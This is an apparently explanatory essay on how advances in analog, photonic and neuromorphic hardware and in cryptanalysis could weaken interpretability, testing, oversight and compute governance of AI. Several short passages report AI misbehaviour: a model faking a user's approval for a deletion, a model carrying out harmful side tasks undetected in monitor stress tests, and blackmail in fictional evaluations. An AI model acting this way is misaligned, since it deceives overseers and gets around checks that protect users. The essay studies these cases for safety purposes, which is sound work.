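# How advances outside machine learning could undermine AI alignment strategies

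## What current alignment and governance methods take for granted

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. AI governance is the use of laws, treaties and company rules to decide who may build such systems and under what conditions. Both fields developed around large neural networks running on digital chips in data centres, and their methods depend on facts about those systems that alignment researchers do not control. They also depend on encryption working and on people's judgement staying roughly the same from year to year. A new kind of chip, a discovery about the brain, an attack on a cipher or an advance in biology could change any of these conditions, and a safety method that depended on them might then work badly or not at all.

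Alignment methods are mostly ways of managing neural networks. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. Training adjusts the weights by trial and error until the outputs score well, so the engineers end up with a network that works, but they don't know how. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, gives the example of a chess program in which anyone looking for a rule about controlling the centre of the board finds a mass of numbers instead.

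### Four methods in use

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then shape its conduct (post-training). The older post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several answers to the same question and training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds a written statement of the values it wants, *Claude's constitution* (2026). During training, the model critiques and revises its own answers against those principles, so human feedback is no longer the only guide (Fortune, 2026). *Teaching Claude why* compares several ways of teaching a model such values, using fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on examples of a model declining such chances cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting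 the examples so that the answers also included reasoning about values cut it to 3%. A quite different set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

Interpretability means working out what a model computes by examining its internal numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a technique that trains one copy of a model to describe the activations at one layer, h, in ordinary English. A second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations as ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two, ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description scores well if it contains enough information to recover h. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt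 in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated foreign replies. A description can score well without being true, and some contain invented details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and then check them by other means.

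Oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check and correct what an AI system does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes several layers of it. Paid crowd workers choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones. An automated audit puts each model through about 720 investigations, and a monitoring system scans the company's internal traffic. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model satisfied it with a quotation the user had never written. The monitor found cases of working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it scanned, a figure that excludes any cases it missed. To see how much a monitor might miss, testers told Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task undetected, using prompts tuned for stealth. It succeeded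 in about 13% of attempts when it reasoned at length first and about 22% when it did not. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes a lightweight system that screens everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more intensive review, in which AI systems help the human judges.

Compute governance steers AI development by tracking or restricting computing hardware and its use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it can be detected, measured and withheld from users, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Some rules set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. These are usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations,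 each roughly one addition or multiplication). The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP of training, and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required reports above 10^26. Governments also restrict exports of advanced chips. The paper discusses stronger measures that remain mostly proposals, including an international chip registry, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and hardware that regulators could control remotely.

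### Eight assumptions

These methods depend on eight assumptions. Each is "load-bearing" for at least one method, a term from assumption-based planning that means a plan would have to change if the assumption failed.

1. Researchers can read weights and activations exactly and cheaply. On a digital chip both are stored numbers, and software can copy them out without error. Natural language autoencoders need this, because their training consumes activations in large batches and grades every description against the true values. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. If the readings themselves carried errors, researchers would have trouble telling a fault in the description from a fault in the measurement.

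2. Testers can freeze a system, copy it and replay it. Automated audits depend on this. Anthropic runs them on a snapshot, a saved set of weights, and the findings carry over to the product because the product uses the same weights. Repetition matters most for rare behaviour. One test in the system card asks whether a model can take an action only 1% of the time, with 4,000 samples per setting. Even that many samples can miss something rarer: an action with a one-in-10,000 chance per run would fail to appear in 4,000 runs about two times in three, since 0.9999^4000 is roughly 0.67. If the system went on learning between runs, the testers would have 4,000 samples from 4,000 slightly different systems, and even this modest statement would no longer follow.

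3. Dangerous capability takes a large, countable amount of compute. Compute thresholds need this one, and its future is in some doubt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) grades the working assumptions of AI safety and finds "capability scales with compute/data" true enough of the past, with a question mark over the future. Sastry and colleagues count algorithmic progress, and narrow models that are dangerous despite using little compute, among the limits of compute governance. Better algorithms can therefore weaken the assumption without any new hardware. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, weighs a different gauge, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed as part of the basis for limits: pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text. That gauge looks at the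 model instead of the machines, though it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

4. The chips come from few suppliers and sit in detectable places. A chip registry is practical only if a handful of firms make the chips, and if the buildings that hold thousands of them draw enough power to be hard to hide. Google DeepMind's defences against misuse rest on a related belief, that dangerous capabilities will appear first in frontier models from centralised development. Shah and colleagues say how it could fail. If the danger came from several simple components working together, a bad actor could rebuild any one of them without its safeguards.

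5. Future systems resemble the networks studied now. Shah and colleagues make this the first of the five core assumptions under their plan. They expect today's approach to keep its lead because it has the expertise and the capital, because continued progress leaves little reason to fund a rival, and because they see no mature rival. Their detailed evidence runs only to 2030. They also concede that if a new paradigm did take over, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate". Their definition of the current paradigm is broad, however: more computation and data, learning and search, and algorithms that use both efficiently. An analog computer, which works with continuous physical quantities such as voltage, could satisfy every part of that definition and still be very hard to read or copy. So the fifth assumption could hold in their sense while the first two failed.

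6. Encryption and digital signatures hold. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. Remote enforcement through hardware would probably use attestation, in which a chip sends a signed statement of what it is and what software it runs. Somebody who could work out the secret key could make an unregistered chip pass for a registered one, and the inspector's records would look perfectly in order.

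7. Human judgement is a stable reference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs people whose rankings reflect what they value, today and when the next model is in training. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) calls those rankings a partial encoding of human values, and the paper works out when an agent with catastrophic values could slip through an imperfect alignment technique. The analysis compares the agent with a true value function. Anything that altered the judges themselves, a drug or a brain implant for instance, would make it harder to say what the comparison should be. A written constitution does not get round the difficulty, since people write it and people decide whether a model lives up to it.

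8. People can recover from a single failure. Most alignment work proceeds by finding a fault, fixing it and testing again. In one fictional scenario Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic changed its training, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on that evaluation. The researchers had time to learn from the failure because it happened in a test, and because, in the company's judgement, models were not yet capable enough for such a fault to be catastrophic. Google DeepMind's plan counts on something similar when it assumes that gradual increases in compute and research effort will not produce sudden jumps in ability. But the damage from a mistake also depends on what is available in the world outside the model. If a cheap and deadly biological tool came within reach, a model with an unchanged error rate would be more dangerous than before.

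### What counts as an outside development

An outside development is an advance in a subject other than machine learning, whether people or AI systems made it. A new memory chip, a map of a brain and an attack on a cipher qualify, but a more efficient way to train a language model does not.

The definition classifies advances by subject because authorship has become a poor guide to which field they belong to. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported a mathematical flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers, and a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. People chose the direction and verified the results, but Claude Mythos Preview did most of the research. The HAWK result would count as an AI advance if classified by authorship, but its subject was lattice mathematics, and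 cryptographers and anyone planning to rely on HAWK had to respond to it.

When models do the cryptanalysis, the arrival of a much more capable model (A) makes a broken signature scheme (B) more likely. The chance of both is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the chance of B once A has happened. A regulator who thinks of A and B as unlikely, unrelated events might use P(B) instead and underestimate the risk. Enforcement that relies on signatures would then be most likely to fail at about the time governments most wanted to use it. Nobody can yet say how strong the link is. The AES attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), still needs an impractical amount of chosen data. Neither the AES attack nor the HAWK attack affects systems in use.

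AI companies may also learn of such a result well before anyone else does, so a researcher who follows only the published literature may hear of it late. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) relays the observation that OpenAI's list of 376 mathematics papers contained no cryptography. It also relays reports that large AI companies had begun privately testing whether their newest models could break important protocols. In early December, the US National Security Agency urged government agencies and businesses to upgrade their encryption immediately. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that the warning followed private disclosures from AI companies, and that government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

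### Four effects on a method

An outside development can stop a method from working, raise its cost, make it irrelevant or strengthen it.

HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review, is an example of the first effect. Birch reports that the model took about 60 hours to find a hidden symmetry that roughly halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest test version, the number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction of about 67 million times, and SC Media reports that the attack takes three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. Larger keys might have saved the scheme but made it less efficient. Its designers confirmed the flaw and, according to Birch, withdrew HAWK from the US standards process, so anyone who had planned to sign chip attestations with it would need another scheme.

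In practice, making a method much more laborious can matter as much as making it impossible. Suppose a new chip lets researchers read each weight only with a random error of typical size σ. If the errors are independent, averaging n readings reduces the error to σ/√n, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many readings. Interpretability would still be possible on such a chip, but a laboratory that now examines every model might have the resources to examine only a few layers of one.

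A method that has become irrelevant is harder to notice, because it keeps running. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of neuromorphic chips, whose brain-inspired designs usually keep memory beside the processor and do work only when a signal arrives. Their activity comes in spikes, so a count of floating-point operations (FLOP) is a poor measure of what they can do. Auditors could correctly apply a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP and still miss a capable system running on such hardware. The paper's language-model benchmark used only 3 billion parameters, so this is evidence of a weakness in the measure and hardly evidence that dangerous neuromorphic systems exist. Irrelevance can also be benign. Shah and colleagues note that if progress under the current paradigm stalled, much of their research would matter less, and so would the danger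 it was meant to address.

The most recent cryptographic scare is an example of the fourth effect, which gets less attention. On 30 November 2026, after two weeks of rumours that a model had broken widely used encryption, Anthropic released four papers. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to withstand such machines. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption, the family both standards belong to, which gives regulators better grounds for building attestation on it.

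## Reading and copying weights on analog hardware

New hardware most threatens the assumptions that researchers can read a network exactly and that testers can copy it. A digital chip stores each weight as a string of bits, but an analog chip stores it as a physical quantity, such as how easily current passes through a speck of material a few dozen nanometres wide. Each speck differs slightly from the others and changes somewhat after engineers set it.

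Engineers build analog in-memory chips mainly to save energy. An ordinary processor moves the weights from memory to its arithmetic units, which uses a lot of power when the network is large. An analog in-memory chip multiplies inside the memory, so only the inputs and outputs have to move.

### How the chip multiplies

Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying a list of inputs, x, by a table of weights, W. Each output is a weighted sum, y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j. The chip gets that sum from the behaviour of electric circuits:

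1. Engineers write each weight into a memory device as a conductance, G, which measures how easily current flows through it. The devices sit where the rows and columns of a grid of wires cross.
2. The chip puts a voltage, V, on each row in proportion to one input.
3. Every device passes a current equal to G × V (Ohm's law), which is one weight times one input.
4. The currents in a column run into the same wire and add up (Kirchhoff's law), so their total is the weighted sum for one output.
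5. A converter at the end of the column turns the total into a digital number.

A column carries 10 + 2 = 12 microamps if it has 0.2 volts across a conductance of 50 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across one of 20 microsiemens. All the columns work at once, so a 512-by-512 grid does about 262,000 multiplications in one step.

A conductance cannot be negative, so designers give each weight a pair of devices and subtract one current from the other. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, write the output of such an array as

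I_i = Σ_j (G⁺_ij − G⁻_ij) x_j V_read,

where V_read is a fixed reading voltage.

Errors enter at nearly every step. Writing is imprecise, and *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip, built by IBM and Micron engineers, that uses only 16 target levels of conductance. The wires' resistance lowers the voltage at distant devices. The current fluctuates from one reading to the next, and the converter rounds it. The conductance also drifts after writing, as the material slowly changes. Narayanan and colleagues put their chip's combined error at 4.1% of the largest output, and the other memory-based chips in their comparison range from 2.7% to 7.4%.

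Averaging many readings of a device reduces the error from random fluctuation, which differs each time. It doesn't correct the error in a device that was off target to begin with or has drifted since, because that error is the same in every reading.

The fixed errors also differ from chip to chip. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) concludes, perhaps too strongly, that developers who copy a trained network's weights to another chip must at least fine-tune the network there, and may also need to recalibrate it as the weights drift. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a speech network kept about 98% of its accuracy when its published weights were written directly onto five IBM chips without retraining.

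### Training around the flaws

Developers train most analog networks digitally, in software, often adding artificial noise so that the network learns to tolerate errors, and then write the finished weights to the chip. A more careful method is to measure the actual chip before training. In *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026) fed random inputs to every cell of a chip that computes with light, recorded each cell's fixed deviations and noise, and used these measurements to build a software model of the chip. They then trained the network on that model.

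In device-in-the-loop training, the physical chip computes the output, so its flaws affect the result. Software then works out which way each weight should move, and a voltage pulse changes the physical device. Renaudineau and colleagues used this method to train a small classifier that distinguishes four species of bear, using 32 numbers that a conventional network extracts from each photograph. Their pulses stay below one volt and can only lower a conductance, so the researchers raise a weight by lowering the conductance of the negative device in its pair. They don't measure the conductance after each pulse, which cuts the energy of an update by a factor of 460 compared with the usual cycle of writing and verifying.

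A single-layer version that ran entirely on the chip averaged 69.5% accuracy over five attempts, ranging from 65.3% to 76.7%. Two-layer versions on up to 8,064 devices reached about 89.5%, compared with 90.0% for standard backpropagation on the same devices. For those larger runs, the team measured the conductances of the physical array and did the multiplications in software, so the best result here came from a network whose weights they had read out.

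Backpropagation, the usual way of computing how each weight should change, is poorly suited to analog circuits because it sends error signals backwards through the network and requires storing activations. Ulmann and colleagues describe an alternative called equilibrium propagation. In this method, the circuit receives an input and settles into a state of minimum energy, then settles again while a weak force nudges the outputs toward the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its own device in the two states. This update uses only local information, so in principle a chip could learn this way without anyone ever recording its weights.

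### Light and heat

Photonic chips do the same multiplication with light. In the cell that Ning and colleagues designed, one branch carries the sum of two numbers and the other their difference. Each branch produces a current proportional to the square of what it carries, and the difference between the currents is proportional to the product of the two numbers, since (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab. After calibration, the measured outputs were off by about 1%.

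These machines are still small. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports a core of 16 × 16 elements that handled the main matrix operations of a four-layer language model, one block at a time. The model classified news articles with an accuracy of 0.905, compared with 0.930 for the electronic original. Training on the core itself was limited to a toy logic problem. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that companies that set out to compute with light have found their most immediate market in carrying data between chips.

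Thermodynamic computers use the random thermal motion of electrons in their calculations. The weights assign an energy, E(x), to every state x of the circuit. The circuit moves randomly among its states, occupying each with a probability proportional to e^(−E(x)/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Two runs from the same starting point will therefore differ by design. A tester could still compare the statistics of many runs, but could not replay a particular run.

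### The largest networks so far

The speech network of Ambrogio and colleagues, with 45 million weights spread over more than 140 million memory devices, appears to be the largest anyone has run on analog memory chips. It gets 7.45% of words wrong in software and at best 9.26% on the chips, about a quarter more. In an earlier configuration, the error rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points after more than a week of drift. The most efficient of the five chips performed 12.4 trillion operations per joule (12.4 TOPS/W). The team estimated 6.7 TOPS/W for a complete system, which would be 14 times better than the best official entry for the same benchmark.

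More recent chips store weights more densely but haven't run bigger networks. The chip of Narayanan and colleagues holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, so a trillion weights would need about 0.2 square metres, the area of three standard silicon wafers. The network they ran on it, which has 11 million weights, recognised ten kinds of image with 95.96% accuracy, against 96.39% in software. The gap was wider with a hundred kinds (76.57% against 79.8%). The chip performed 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt. Mackin, Rasch and colleagues, in *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, put a small language model with 7.1 million distinct weights on one chip and lost 1.8% in accuracy on average. Drift lowered accuracy by about another 5% over 30 days, but recalibration reduced that loss to under 1%.

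Reading analog weights more precisely uses more energy. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) reports 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt when the chip reads its weights in a fast, rough mode, and 2.48 trillion in a slower, more precise mode.

Researchers have so far tested large language models against simulated analog noise. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) noted in March that earlier evaluations stopped at models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. By October, Li, Wu and Chen had adapted an 8-billion-parameter model in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026), keeping its original weights fixed and training a small set of extra weights to compensate for the errors. Noise does more damage in some parts of a network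 than in others. In the speech network, Ambrogio and colleagues found the small layer that picks the next letter so sensitive to noise that they computed it digitally.

Training on the device lags much further behind. The 8,064 devices of Renaudineau and colleagues amount to about 4,000 weights, at two devices per weight. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the number in the speech network. Every larger network described here started as a digital file that its developers still had.

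### Mortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, imagines a machine that has no file of weights to copy. Digital computers need a lot of energy and must be made precisely so that the same program will run identically on all of them. A computer that learns what to do could work without that guarantee, so it could use very low-power analog parts and learn to exploit each part's quirks, even if nobody had a good model of them. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge works only on the device that learned it and dies with that device.

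The knowledge can then pass to another machine only by distillation, which means training the new machine on the old one's outputs. If the old machine gives each possible answer a probability p and the new one gives it q, training reduces the average of Σ p log(p/q) over the training inputs, which reaches zero when the two agree on them. Distillation carries over behaviour on those inputs, but the new machine may behave differently on others. Hinton also calls the process slow and painful.

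How much energy this would save is uncertain. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) starts with the usual comparison to the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. A person speaking 200 words a minute therefore uses about 6 joules a word. Language models on ordinary graphics processors already use less, because they serve many users at once and so spread the energy used to fetch the weights. A robot or a hearing aid has only one user, so the case for mortal hardware is stronger there than in a data centre.

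Hinton's comparison also suggests that mortal machines would be safer than digital ones, because they could not combine their experience as quickly. Thousands of identical digital copies can study different data and then pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes, so that each copy's weights change by (1/K) Σ Δw_k, where K is the number of copies. Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and it supports the worry that people could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted control. Mortal machines could not average their weights, because a given weight in one device has no exact counterpart in another. Hinton does not expect them to outcompete digital ones, however, because backpropagation on digital hardware scales better than any learning procedure yet found for analog machines.

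The safety argument has two weaknesses even if the hardware is as mortal as Hinton supposes. The first is that distillation between machines need not be as slow as human teaching, which is slow partly because people talk slowly. Olin-Ammentorp puts human communication at around ten bits per second, and at that speed sending a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 25,000 years. Two machines joined by a cable could exchange outputs many millions of times faster. The second weakness is that safety testers also need copies. Without them, a manufacturer of ten thousand machines would have to audit ten thousand slightly different systems.

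Critics also doubt that the hardware would be so hard to copy. Designers can add taps that read the activations between groups of layers and take little space or energy, and a student machine can then learn one group at a time. Engineers who can write weights but not read them could distil the network once into a digital machine and copy it from there. They could also change one input at a time and work out the weights from the change at the nearest tap. This takes many probes, but analog chips are fast. In *Hinton*, the gears to ascension (2023), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, suggests scanning the chip and then distilling, which should give a closer copy than distillation alone.

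The same writer concedes part of Hinton's case, agreeing that if a network has learned to use its device's errors, the same weights will behave differently on another device. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning (2024)* says that brain-inspired learning rules in general can work around manufacturing flaws, which ties each network to its own chip. But someone who wants to inspect a network can use a software model of its chip instead of a second analog chip, as long as the model includes the measured flaws. Ning and colleagues already build such models for training.

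### Reading out a trillion weights

Reading one weight on an ordinary analog grid is simple. The operator puts a voltage on a single row and leaves the others at zero, and the current in each column then gives the conductance of one device. Engineers routinely do this when they write weights, reading each value back and correcting it until it is close enough.

Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 3% of the full range, and an auditor wants 8-bit accuracy. Eight bits divide the range into 256 steps, so the error must stay within half a step, or 1/512 of the range (0.195%). Averaging n readings reduces the standard deviation to 3%/√n, which equals 0.195% when n = (3/0.195)², or about 236. With that many readings, about two-thirds of the measured weights would be within half a step of their true values. Raising that share to 95% takes four times as many readings.

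For 10^12 weights, 236 readings each come to 2.36 × 10^14. The time then depends on how many converters the chip has and how fast they work:

| Time per reading | 1,000 converters | 1,000,000 converters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nanoseconds (10^8 per second) | about 40 minutes | about 2.4 seconds |
| 360 nanoseconds | about 24 hours | about 85 seconds |

Narayanan and colleagues measured the slower speed for a full multiplication. Their chip has 2,048 converters for about 25 million weights and uses two per weight. At the slower speed, one pass over all the weights would take about 9 milliseconds and 236 passes about two seconds, ignoring the time to switch between layers of memory. An auditor may not need that many passes. If the auditor only has to tell 16 levels apart, half a step is 3.1% of the range, and a single reading meets the same standard.

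Drift and fixed errors are harder to deal with, because averaging repeated readings doesn't remove them. Better measurement can correct some of these errors. Ambrogio and colleagues stored certain weights twice, once with the sign reversed, and ran the inputs through both versions so that fixed imbalances in the surrounding circuits cancelled. Drift can also be slow. Renaudineau and colleagues programmed 3,456 devices on a range from 16 to 100 microsiemens, and after 90 days, 90.7% had moved by less than 3 microsiemens. Because the chip computes with the drifted weights, a safety auditor should measure their current values and repeat the measurements later.

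### What interpretability loses

Noise in the weights is a smaller problem for interpretability than missing activations. For example, natural language autoencoders describe a network's activations in English and are trained to rebuild them from the description with as little squared error as possible. If each of d activations has an independent error of typical size σ, the noise adds dσ² to that squared error on average, however good the description. With an error of 4.1% of the maximum and activations typically a quarter of the maximum, the noise would make up about 3% of the variation in the activations, while current autoencoders already fail to recover 20% to 40% of it. Noise affects a linear probe even less. A probe detects one feature, such as whether a request looks harmful, by adding up activations with fixed weights, and its error along a direction of unit length is only σ, however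 large d is.

Random variation is more of a problem for experiments that compare two runs. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one internal value with its value from another run and sees how the output changes. On a repeatable digital system, one pair of runs can be enough to detect a small effect. On analog hardware, if the effect is a tenth of the random variation between runs, detecting it at three standard errors takes about 1,800 runs with the change and 1,800 without. Testing 10,000 components this way would take 36 million runs.

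Editing weights is awkward because rewriting them is slow and, as Ulmann and colleagues note, frequent writing wears the devices out. Researchers could not casually delete a thousand connections and then restore them. Removing a whole input is easy, because the operator only has to withhold its voltage. Methods that use gradients to trace an output back through the network would need a software model of the chip. Behavioural testing would change least, because language model outputs are usually partly random, so testers already repeat their trials.

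All the internal methods fail if the activations never leave the analog circuit. Designers have a reason to keep them there, because converters can use more energy and area than the analog computation itself. Ulmann and colleagues therefore describe an ideal accelerator that would convert only the network's final output. Parts of the IBM speech chip already pass signals between grids as pulses of varying length, with no digital step. But Ambrogio and colleagues say that transformers, the design behind today's language models, need digital signals for attention. An analog language model with this design would therefore still have some points where researchers could read activations.

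### Physics or design

Weights are harder to read exactly on analog hardware, but the figures above indicate that it takes little effort on any chip whose rows an operator can drive one at a time and whose columns have converters. When weights can't be read, it is mostly because the chip's designers left those parts out. Physics would be a real obstacle if a machine's behaviour depended on so many uncontrolled details of each device that no manageable list of weights could describe it. Hinton's proposal points toward such machines, but nobody has trained a large one.

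Design choices that save energy also tend to make the weights harder to read and copy. Lavdevant, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The hardware is the software*, argue that forcing a physical device to imitate ideal arithmetic takes complicated circuits and tightly controlled conditions, which reduce efficiency. The 460-fold saving on weight updates came from no longer checking each weight, and leaving out the converters between layers would save more. Regulators or customers who want inspectable chips would therefore have to ask for read-out circuits and a stored digital copy of the weights before manufacturers settle the design. Adding converters to a finished chip would be much harder than including them from the start.

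## Auditing spiking chips and living neurons

An analog chip may be hard to read, but its behaviour stays roughly constant once its developers have written the weights. Some brain-inspired systems keep learning during use, so a system tested in January may behave differently in March. This undermines the assumption that testers can freeze a system, copy it and replay it. The problem is fairly small for digital spiking chips, because engineers can read out their memory, but much larger for living neurons, because nobody can read out theirs.

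### How spiking networks compute and learn

Units in an ordinary neural network pass numbers to one another. Units in a spiking neural network send brief pulses, or spikes, so part of the information lies in when a spike arrives. The standard model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has one internal quantity, V, the membrane potential, which follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t).

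Here, I is the incoming current, R is a resistance, V_rest is the value V returns to without input, and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V drops back.

Digital chips compute this in time steps. *Migrate Computation, Not Data* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, at each step, the chip reads a neuron's potential and weights from memory, adds the weighted input spikes, applies the leak and checks the threshold. Suppose V keeps 90% of its value at each step, each input spike adds 0.3, and the threshold is 1. Four spikes in consecutive steps take V to 0.30, 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03, so the neuron fires. If the same spikes come ten steps apart, V never reaches 0.5 and the neuron does not fire.

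Many spiking systems learn by local rules, which change a weight using only information available at that connection. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. If Δt is the receiving neuron's spike time minus the sending neuron's, a common form is

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) when Δt < 0.

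With A₊ = 0.01 and τ₊ = 20 milliseconds, a 10-millisecond gap adds about 0.006 to the weight and a 40-millisecond gap adds about 0.0014. The rule has no built-in end to training, so the weights keep changing as long as spikes arrive, unless someone switches the rule off.

In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025) built the first system that learns continuously from a stream of data on Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic research chip. It sorts video frames into 40 kinds of object. A conventional network with frozen weights turns each frame into 1,280 numbers, and the chip compares them with up to 300 stored examples, called prototypes. The closer a prototype matches, the sooner its neuron fires, and the first to fire determines the answer. If nothing matches well enough, or the answer is wrong, the chip writes the new input into the weights of an unused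 neuron. After 25 rounds of learning, the system was right 90.0% of the time. A conventional method that rehearses old examples reached 90.8%, but used 341 times as much energy per learning step on a small Nvidia computer. The most accurate method reached 96.2%.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

Suppose testers run 3,000 trials on a saved copy and see no failures. They can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But that holds only for the saved weights, w₀. To say anything about the weights after some time in use, w_t, they would need a limit on how fast behaviour can change as the weights do, such as

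|p(w_t) − p(w₀)| ≤ L ‖w_t − w₀‖,

where p is the failure rate. Nobody has a useful value of L for a large network.

Testers could examine how the system learns by giving many copies of it different histories of experience and seeing how each copy changes. They could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible histories, since ten kinds of experience in sequences of 20 make 10^20 of them. It would probably be more productive to search for the histories that lead to the worst outcomes, as an attacker would.

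A developer can also make a chip easier to audit by restricting what changes. In the Loihi 2 classifier, only the last layer learns, and each prototype freezes once written. An auditor can therefore reconstruct the layer at any earlier moment from its final weights and the order in which the prototypes appeared. The layer has 1,280 × 300 = 384,000 weights of 8 bits each, so a complete copy takes up 384 kilobytes. The learning process is also reproducible bit for bit.

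This convenience exists partly because the software can't yet run the full learning rule on the chip. Hajizada and colleagues have run the full version only in simulation. In it, prototypes keep changing and the system rounds each update up or down at random. *Brian2Loihi* (2021), an emulator of the first Loihi chip, includes similar random rounding. Reproducing such a system's history would require its starting weights and a record of its inputs and random numbers.

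An ordinary network on an ordinary processor would be just as hard to certify if it kept training after release, so none of these difficulties comes from the spikes.

### The case that current rules fail

Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic systems defeat two regulatory tools besides compute thresholds. Inspecting the weights achieves little because the chip keeps changing them and holds them in analog or low-level digital forms that are "inherently difficult to record, freeze, or reproduce", so a certificate soon goes out of date. Documenting the data doesn't work either, because these systems learn from whatever their sensors pick up, with no separate training phase and no declared dataset that an auditor could check for bias or consent.

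The point about data is the most persuasive. A household robot that learns from what it sees collects most of its training data after the inspector has left. The manufacturer could have the robot record everything, but a permanent video of someone's home would create a consent problem.

Kashif and colleagues want auditors to study the network's dynamics instead of static weight maps. Auditors would look for attractors, which are patterns of activity that the network settles into from many starting points. They would also measure synchrony (how much neurons fire together) and stability margins (how large a disturbance the network can absorb before it moves to a different pattern).

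Physicists already describe some devices this way. Milano, Michieletti and colleagues (2025), in *Self-organizing neuromorphic nanowire networks as stochastic dynamical systems*, model a tangle of conducting wires as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a quantity X is pulled back toward an average μ while random noise pushes it about:

dX = θ(μ − X) dt + σ dW.

A disturbance shrinks on average by a factor of e^(−θt), so an auditor could measure θ before and after a period of use to see whether the system had become less stable. A drop in θ would be a sensible warning sign, but the measurement would not show whether the system's behaviour was acceptable, because a very stable system can still do something harmful. Kashif and colleagues don't try the method on a working chip, so it remains unclear which dynamical measurements, if any, would identify a dangerous system.

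They also suggest a simpler statistic, the weight-change ratio, which is the fraction of weights modified in some period. A low, steady ratio is supposed to indicate a mostly frozen model. But adding a prototype to the Loihi 2 classifier changes at most 1,280 of its 384,000 weights, or 0.33%, and one mislabelled prototype could make the system misidentify an object it previously recognised. The ratio would work better as a trigger for retesting than as evidence of safety.

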